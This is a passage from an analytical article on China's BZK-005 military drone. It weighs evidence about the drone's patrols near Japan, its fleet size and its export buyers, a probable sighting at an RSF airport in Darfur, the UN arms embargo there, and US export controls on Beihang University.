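The BZK-005 and TB-001 rarely appear together in the published record. They flew the same route on 4 August 2022, just after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Kawakami tentatively suggests that the drones were checking where Chinese missiles had landed and practising damage assessment. In the two later annual lists, the two types never appear on the same day.

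On three of the BZK-005's four flights in those lists, other aircraft used the same route on the same day, Y-9s twice and a GJ-2 once. Flying with a Y-9 would be useful for ELINT, because two aircraft can take bearings on a ship's radar at the same moment. A lone drone has to take them one after another, and the ship may move in between. The lists don't show whether the crews were working together.

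The drones also burden Japan, whether or not the PLA intends this. Kawakami points out that Japan sends expensive crewed fighters to meet comparatively cheap drones, which uses up fuel and parts and adds to the work of pilots and mechanics.

### The supposed airspace violation of April 2019

Some online reference entries say that Japan intercepted a BZK-005 in April 2019 after it violated Japanese airspace. The Ministry of Defense release usually cited for this is dated 23 January 2019, before the reported interception. Its English version, *Statistics on Scrambles up to the Third Quarter of FY2018* (2019), lists a flight over the East China Sea on 10 April 2018. It marks both the aircraft's nationality and its type as "presumed" and does not mention a violation.

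The ministry repeated the entry in its annual report of 12 April 2019, *平成３０年度の緊急発進実施状況について*, which may explain the wrong year. That report lists zero airspace violations for fiscal year 2018.

The later record rules out the claim more firmly. By March 2026, Japan had publicly reported 49 violations of its airspace since 1967. None took place in April 2019, and none involved a BZK-005. Four involved Chinese aircraft, and the only drone among them was a small one near the Senkaku Islands in May 2017.

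The mistake probably comes from confusing national airspace with an air defence identification zone. Japan monitors aircraft in its zone, but most of the zone is international airspace. Army Recognition (2024) made this distinction in its report on the BZK-005 flight of 9 August 2024.

### Taiwanese reports, bases, broadcasts and wreckage

Japan's lists do not cover the Taiwan Strait. For patrols there and over the Bashi Channel, Janes also draws on information from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense. Taiwan's reports can fill in the part of a route that Japan doesn't publish. But as with Japan's reports, a radar track shows only that something flew past, and identifying the type of aircraft takes a photograph or other evidence.

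Both governments also have reasons to draw attention to Chinese flights. Kawakami's slides, for example, go from the drone counts to Japan's request for 128.7 billion yen for uncrewed coastal defences. This is a reason to be careful with official descriptions of a trend, but it hardly weakens a clear photograph as evidence of a flight.

Satellite images show where the drones are based. According to The Diplomat (2017), China has stationed BZK-005s on Daishan Island in Hangzhou Bay, near Shanghai, and an image from April 2015 reportedly shows three of them there. This count is a minimum, since other aircraft may have been in hangars or in the air. The versions of the BZK-005 are also hard to tell apart from above, because the ELINT pods and antennas hang underneath.

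Combining a drone's likely base with a map of its flight can help show how far it flew and how it was controlled. Daishan is roughly 700 km from the Miyako Strait, or about four hours at the BZK-005's cruising speed. If the drone that flew to the sea off Amami Oshima in February 2025 started from Daishan, it covered about 2,400 km in some 14 hours. For much of that time it was too far from the mainland for a direct radio link, so either its satellite link works in regular service or it can fly long pre-programmed routes.

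Chinese state media provide the closest views of the BZK-005 and sometimes name the operator, as with the navy's two-pod version. But they choose what to show, and outsiders can learn little from footage of a drone at an airfield about how many there are or where they patrol.

Crashes give outsiders evidence that the PLA does not choose to release. In August 2011, a BZK-005 crashed in a field near Xingtai, in Hebei province, and photographs of the wreckage appeared on Chinese websites. The crash showed that the drone was flying over northern China by then. Photographs of wreckage can also reveal a drone's materials and construction, but they cannot establish the cause of the crash on their own. One accident is also not enough to estimate how often the BZK-005 crashes.

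### Entry into service and fleet size

Janes dates the BZK-005's entry into service to 2007 for the air force and 2009 for the navy, while the Mitchell Institute dates its initial operational capability to 2010. These dates are compatible because a service can receive its first aircraft years before it has enough trained crews, spare parts and ground stations to use them. The first delivery may have been in 2007 and the first usable unit in 2010. However, the Mitchell Institute gives one date for both services, and neither source publishes the evidence behind its dates.

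The usual figures for the BZK-005 fleet, 84 aircraft in the air force and 21 in the navy, come from two 2018 handbooks in Andreas Rupprecht's *Modern Chinese Warplanes* series. Analysts generally make such estimates by identifying units from serial numbers and satellite images, then multiplying by the number of aircraft they think a unit has. Since 84 is four times 21, both figures may rest on the same assumption about unit size, in which case an error in that assumption would make both wrong.

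The total of 105 aircraft is best treated as a rough guide to the fleet in 2018. The figures don't account for later deliveries, losses or retirements, and neither Janes' May 2026 analysis nor the Mitchell Institute's entry gives a newer total.

### The Project 2049 Institute's early study

Six months before the 2013 flight near the Senkakus, Easton and Hsiao tried to map the whole Chinese drone programme in *The Chinese People's Liberation Army's Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Project* (2013), a study for the Project 2049 Institute, an American think tank. They used Chinese technical papers, company pages, news reports and a court case about a debt. Kania, who cited their study in testimony to a US congressional commission, warned that such research must allow for sources that may be untrue or incomplete.

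Several of their findings have held up. They credited Beihang's institute with the BZK-005, as CASI did twelve years later. They expected drones to watch disputed seas in the short term and later to extend the PLA's reach into the western Pacific. The flights near the Senkakus and beyond the Miyako Strait fit both predictions.

Easton and Hsiao's account of who would command the drones looks weaker. They thought it likely, though unconfirmed, that the General Staff Department and the missile force controlled the high-altitude long-endurance drones, while the air force, navy and army had drones for tactical work and training. They suggested that a General Staff unit at Shahe, a suburb of Beijing, might fly the BZK-005. Later sources name the air force and navy as its operators. Easton and Hsiao may still have been right about 2013, because the PLA could have moved the aircraft when it abolished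 the General Staff Department in its 2016 reorganisation.

They also called the BZK-005 "low observable", meaning hard to detect. Japan has repeatedly intercepted it on these routes, so it does not always escape detection, although nobody outside the PLA knows how many flights Japan has missed.

Easton and Hsiao also worried that operators would take greater risks with no pilot aboard, but so far there are no published reports of a BZK-005 violating Japanese airspace.

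Easton and Hsiao found that Chinese military writing strongly emphasizes using drones to find and track American aircraft carriers for long-range missiles. The BZK-005 has the endurance and sensors to help with this, and it patrols waters that a carrier might cross. To hit a moving ship, the PLA would also have to send the ship's position to a missile unit quickly enough for the missile to find the ship. No published account of a BZK-005 flight shows the drone doing that.

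## Foreign buyers, the Sudan sighting and export controls

Beihang UAS began offering the BZK-005 abroad in November 2018, when it displayed the BZK-005E at the Zhuhai air show. According to Army Recognition, the company said at the show that the PLA's navy, air force and intelligence units already flew the BZK-005.

NORINCO later displayed the drone at arms fairs, where it also used the name Sky Saker FX1000A. Onuoha (2026), in *Chinese Long-Range BZK-005 drone spotted at Nyala Airport*, lists displays in Abu Dhabi in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in Paris in June 2026. The first two displays took place before NORINCO agreed to buy control of the drone's manufacturer in July 2023.

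### Who has bought it

Only one foreign customer, Mauritania, is well documented. Sources also name Indonesia and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. The evidence reaches a different stage in each case:

| Reported user | Agreement or order | Delivery | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garuda Indonesia | Partnership announced in April 2019 | No evidence | No evidence |
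| Mauritania | Contract not published | Drones with Mauritanian markings shown in June 2024 | One crashed in May 2026 |
| RSF | Unknown | One drone at an RSF airport by 6 May 2026 | No documented flight or strike |

Garuda, Indonesia's national airline, wanted drones to carry cargo between outlying islands. The trade publisher FlightGlobal ran a report headlined "Garuda and Beihang UAS Technology partner on cargo UAVs". Some online reference entries cite this report for the claim that Garuda bought three BZK-005s in 2019, but the headline mentions only a partnership.

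Onuoha and Sudan Tribune's *Advanced drone linked to UAE state company spotted at Nyala airport* (2026) both say Indonesia operates at least three of the drones, but neither gives a delivery date, a photograph or a record of a flight. Onuoha also calls Mauritania the only confirmed export customer, which is hard to reconcile with an Indonesian fleet. Most likely, writers copying one another reported a number from the 2019 plans first as a purchase and then as a fleet in service.

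The evidence for Mauritania is much better. In June 2024, television footage showed President Mohamed Ould Sheikh al-Ghazouani being briefed on drones that the country was acquiring. Nobody named the type, but Binnie reports in the Janes article *New UAV type deployed to support Sudan's RSF* that some of the aircraft looked like BZK-005s and had Mauritanian markings. The markings are good evidence that Mauritania had at least begun to receive them.

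The usual figure of eight aircraft for Mauritania is less certain, because the articles that repeat it cite no contract and no image showing all eight. The country does fly them, since its military reported that one crashed on 23 May 2026.

### Identifying the drone at Nyala

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been fighting since April 2023. The RSF holds Nyala, the capital of South Darfur, and reopened the city's airport in September 2024. From December 2024, satellite images showed Chinese-made drones there with wingspans of about 12 metres. On 6 May 2026, a satellite belonging to the American company Vantor photographed a much larger aircraft there.

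Binnie measured a wingspan of about 18 metres and described a twin-boom tail with a propeller at the back. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which monitors the war by satellite, published its own analysis on 2 June. The lab put the wingspan at 18.8 to 19 metres, the length at about 10 metres and the width of the horizontal tail at 4.5 metres. The wings were straight and tapered.

The aircraft is too large to be one of the smaller drones already at the airport. Yale also compared it with the Chinese Wing Loong-10, the American MQ-9A Reaper and the Iranian Shahed 129, which were easy to rule out because none has a twin-boom tail.

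Binnie also considered the Shahpar III, a drone advertised by the Pakistani company GIDS. It is harder to distinguish from the BZK-005 because the two look very similar. Its stated wingspan is 19.8 metres, and the BZK-005E's is 18 metres. Binnie's own measurement is closer to the BZK-005E's wingspan, but Yale's measurement of 18.9 metres is exactly halfway between the two. It differs from each by 0.9 metres, which is only about three pixels in the sharpest commercial satellite images, where each pixel is about 30 cm across.

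Other evidence makes the Shahpar III unlikely. Binnie notes that it has not entered service. Pakistan also tends to arm the other side in Sudan, the army. In an article republished as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the Sudanese outlet Ayin surveyed both sides' weapons and found Pakistani-linked drones only with the army.

It is less certain that the drone was the E variant than that it was a BZK-005. Binnie's article calls the BZK-005 the best match without specifying the E, though Sudan Tribune reports that Janes considered the E likely and that Yale had high confidence in it. Dimensions alone can't identify the variant, because the TYW-1 and the BZK-005E differ in size by less than one pixel in the imagery. The E is still the natural guess, since NORINCO has been promoting that model to foreign buyers.

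The two identifications are also not fully independent, because both relied on the 6 May image and Janes was among the outside experts who reviewed Yale's findings. Yale's earlier work at Nyala also shows that a drone's size and layout are easier to establish from satellite images than its maker. Dabanga's *Yale HRL report* described how the lab identified three of the smaller drones as FH-95s in January 2025. Later reports mostly call them CH-95s, a similar drone from a different Chinese design family.

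The evidence indicates that the drone seen in Sudan was very likely a BZK-005. A clear photograph from the ground, or wreckage with a maker's plate, would confirm or rule out that identification.

### What the RSF could do with it

An image of a parked aircraft doesn't show what is inside it or whether it has flown. Onuoha notes that Yale says the same about payloads and intentions in its statement of methods. The BZK-005E can carry missiles, but nobody has shown that this one carried any.

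The BZK-005E would greatly extend the RSF's range. *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026) gives the CH-95's range as 250 km. Khartoum is about 900 km from Nyala, and Port Sudan, which served as the army's wartime capital, is about 1,550 km away. Both are within the BZK-005E's advertised radius of more than 2,000 km. A round trip to Khartoum at 170 km/h would take about 11 of the 40 hours the drone can fly with a light load.

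But at that distance the drone can send back live pictures only by satellite, so the RSF would need satellite capacity, ground equipment and people who can run both. It may be able to hire the people, since its commander has acknowledged employing Colombian mercenaries to oversee drone operations. A United Nations fact-finding mission estimated that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors had joined the RSF's war effort, though no source links any of the Colombians to this drone.

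Drone strikes have become the leading cause of civilian deaths in the war. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's under-secretary-general for political affairs, attributed more than 1,100 civilian deaths to them between January and June 2026, about 80% of the civilian deaths recorded in that period. Both sides carry out drone strikes, and no published account links any of the strikes to a BZK-005. Ayin's list of RSF drones, published more than four months after the Nyala image, doesn't include the BZK-005.

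### The alleged route through the United Arab Emirates

The main suspected supplier is International Golden Group (IGG), an arms distributor in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). NORINCO has displayed the BZK-005E under IGG's banner, and the two companies have worked together on a laboratory for unmanned systems since at least 2019. EDGE, a state-owned Emirati arms conglomerate, bought its majority stake in IGG in January 2024, so IGG was not part of the group at the Abu Dhabi shows of 2022 and 2023.

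Yale's researchers supported their argument with the case of a Chinese AH-4 howitzer, made by NORINCO, which they had identified near the Darfur city of El Fasher in November 2024. The UAE is the only country known to operate the AH-4, and IGG distributes it. If the howitzer reached the RSF through the UAE, another NORINCO weapon could have done the same.

The UN fact-finding mission's report of September 2026 strengthens the general case. The mission found that equipment in RSF areas matched systems that other countries had exported to the UAE, including AH-4s and Chinese air defence systems, according to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026). It also found that people and entities linked to the UAE "played a significant role" in networks that supported the RSF (Africanews, 2026). *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran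 & Sudan* (Ball, 2026) identifies two other drone models used by the RSF as Emirati.

The UAE is known to own AH-4s, but no published source shows that it ever bought the BZK-005E. The drone was displayed at a trade fair, but that does not establish a sale. On the available evidence, the UAE is still the most plausible route, mainly because so much other equipment seems to have come that way. A direct sale from China or a transfer by another owner would also explain the image, but no source offers evidence for either.

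The UAE's mission in Geneva denied involvement in the war and said the country had not "provided arms or any related materiel to any party", in a statement quoted in *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* (Ata, 2026). The statement responded to the fact-finding mission's report as a whole and did not address the drone at Nyala.

NORINCO, a Chinese state group, controls the manufacturer and also markets the drone, so it should hold both the production and the sales records. Yale's researchers called on China "to account for how it arrived in RSF's arsenal", as quoted in Sudan War Monitor's *Sudan's RSF Acquires New Drones and Armored Cars* (2026). None of the reports on the sighting includes a reply from China. When Reuters asked about different drones at Nyala in 2025, China's foreign ministry denied any knowledge of them and called its approach to arms exports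 "prudent and responsible", according to The Independent.

### The arms embargo on Darfur

The drone's location matters legally because the UN Security Council's arms embargo covers Darfur, the western region that includes Nyala, but not the rest of Sudan. Supplying the same drone to the army in Port Sudan, for use outside Darfur, would not breach the embargo.

The embargo was in force when the satellite passed over. The Council had extended it for a year in September 2025, as the United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sudan Sanctions Regime, Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2791 (2025)* (2025) records. Sudan Tribune reported that Yale found the transfer had violated Resolution 1591, the 2005 resolution behind the sanctions, but in the passage that Sudan War Monitor quoted, Yale wrote only that the transfer "may constitute a violation". The cautious wording is better while the supplier is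 unknown, although it is hard to think of a lawful way for the RSF to receive a military drone in Darfur.

Sudan War Monitor describes the Darfur embargo as technically in effect but not enforced, and the large amount of foreign equipment there supports this. In August 2026 the United States proposed extending the embargo to all of Sudan and tightening restrictions on drones and supply networks.

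Russia and China opposed the change. China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, argued that a wider embargo would worsen the humanitarian situation and might break up the country (Lederer, 2026, *UN extends partial Sudan arms embargo for a month while talks continue*). The UAE says it supports a nationwide embargo, which would also cut off the army's suppliers.

The Jerusalem Post's *US push to expand Sudan arms embargo blocked by Russia, China* reports that on 8 October the Council extended the existing Darfur measures only until 11 December 2026. It gave the panel that monitors the sanctions until 11 January 2027. The panel could still ask China and the UAE for sales records.

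### Beihang on the US Entity List

Separately from the embargo, which restricts where finished weapons go, US export controls restrict the technology that reaches Beihang's designers. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters need special permission to supply. The University of Georgia's *Foreign Universities Listed as Parties of Concern by the Commerce Department* reproduces Beihang's entry, with its citations to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The first citation is dated 14 May 2001, and others followed in 2005 and 2010.

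The entry requires a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Officials review applications case by case under section 744.3, which covers rockets and unmanned aircraft, explicitly including reconnaissance drones. They refuse a licence if the export would contribute materially to such rockets or aircraft.

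The legal basis for the listing closely matches the UAV institute's work, but it doesn't prove that the institute was the reason the university was listed, because the same section also covers missiles and the entry is for the whole university.

Beihang's licence requirement is not a ban, and on paper its terms are milder than those for Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing Institute of Technology, two other members of the Seven Sons. The Commerce Department listed both in 2020 with a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse licence applications by default.

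Under the listing, Beihang's engineers can still read published American research and buy foreign equipment that contains little or no controlled American technology. Joint research isn't automatically illegal either, but the University of Georgia requires its export control office to vet collaborations, visitors and exchanges of information with listed institutions.

### The Ningbo institute and the NASA contractor

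Another gap in the export controls was a legally separate affiliate, the Ningbo Institute of Technology, which Beihang and the city of Ningbo founded in 2018. By December 2022 it shared 140 aerospace patents with the university, including some on drone systems, according to the research company Kharon. The licence requirement that applied to the university did not cover the institute until 2 March 2023, when the Commerce Department added ten Beihang-affiliated institutes to the list.

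The American announcement called it the "Ningbo Innovation Institute", a direct translation of its Chinese name, and left out its official English name. An exporter who searched only for the official name could have missed the entry.

Kharon also describes a criminal case from the year before, in which US prosecutors charged a person who had worked for a NASA contractor with covertly passing sensitive aeronautics software to Beihang through a Beijing company. Kharon doesn't mention the UAV institute or any drone in its account, so the case is evidence about the university's access to American software, not about the BZK-005.

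### How far the controls slow Beihang down

The NASA contractor case supports the argument that the controls have some effect, since a buyer that can order software openly has little reason to obtain it secretly through another company. Buying it secretly takes longer, makes technical support harder to get and exposes the people involved to prosecution. The Ningbo institute clearly expected a listing to matter, because it warned potential suppliers in a 2020 tender document that it "could be added".

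NORINCO's 2022 request for Beihang's help with technical bottlenecks is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the speech didn't mention American controls or drones.

The Ningbo institute could still buy Western equipment while its parent was under restrictions. Between 2021 and 2023 it bought American circuit-board design software from the developer's Chinese partner. It also bought a machine for testing metal fatigue, which an American-owned company had made in Britain. Other instruments came from Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, including equipment for measuring airflow. These purchases don't show that anyone broke the law, since the institute was unlisted for most of the period.

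The BZK-005's history is the strongest evidence that export controls have limited effect. The United States listed Beihang three years before the drone first appeared in public and about six years before it entered service. Beihang therefore completed much, perhaps most, of the project under American restrictions, which may have delayed the drone or made it more expensive but did not stop it.

Chinese suppliers have since reduced the need for foreign parts in at least one important area. The ELINT pod and the radar-locating equipment that Janes associates with the newer versions both come from Chinese makers. An American licence requirement on Beihang doesn't prevent it from buying these and can affect them only indirectly, if their makers still depend on American components or design software.
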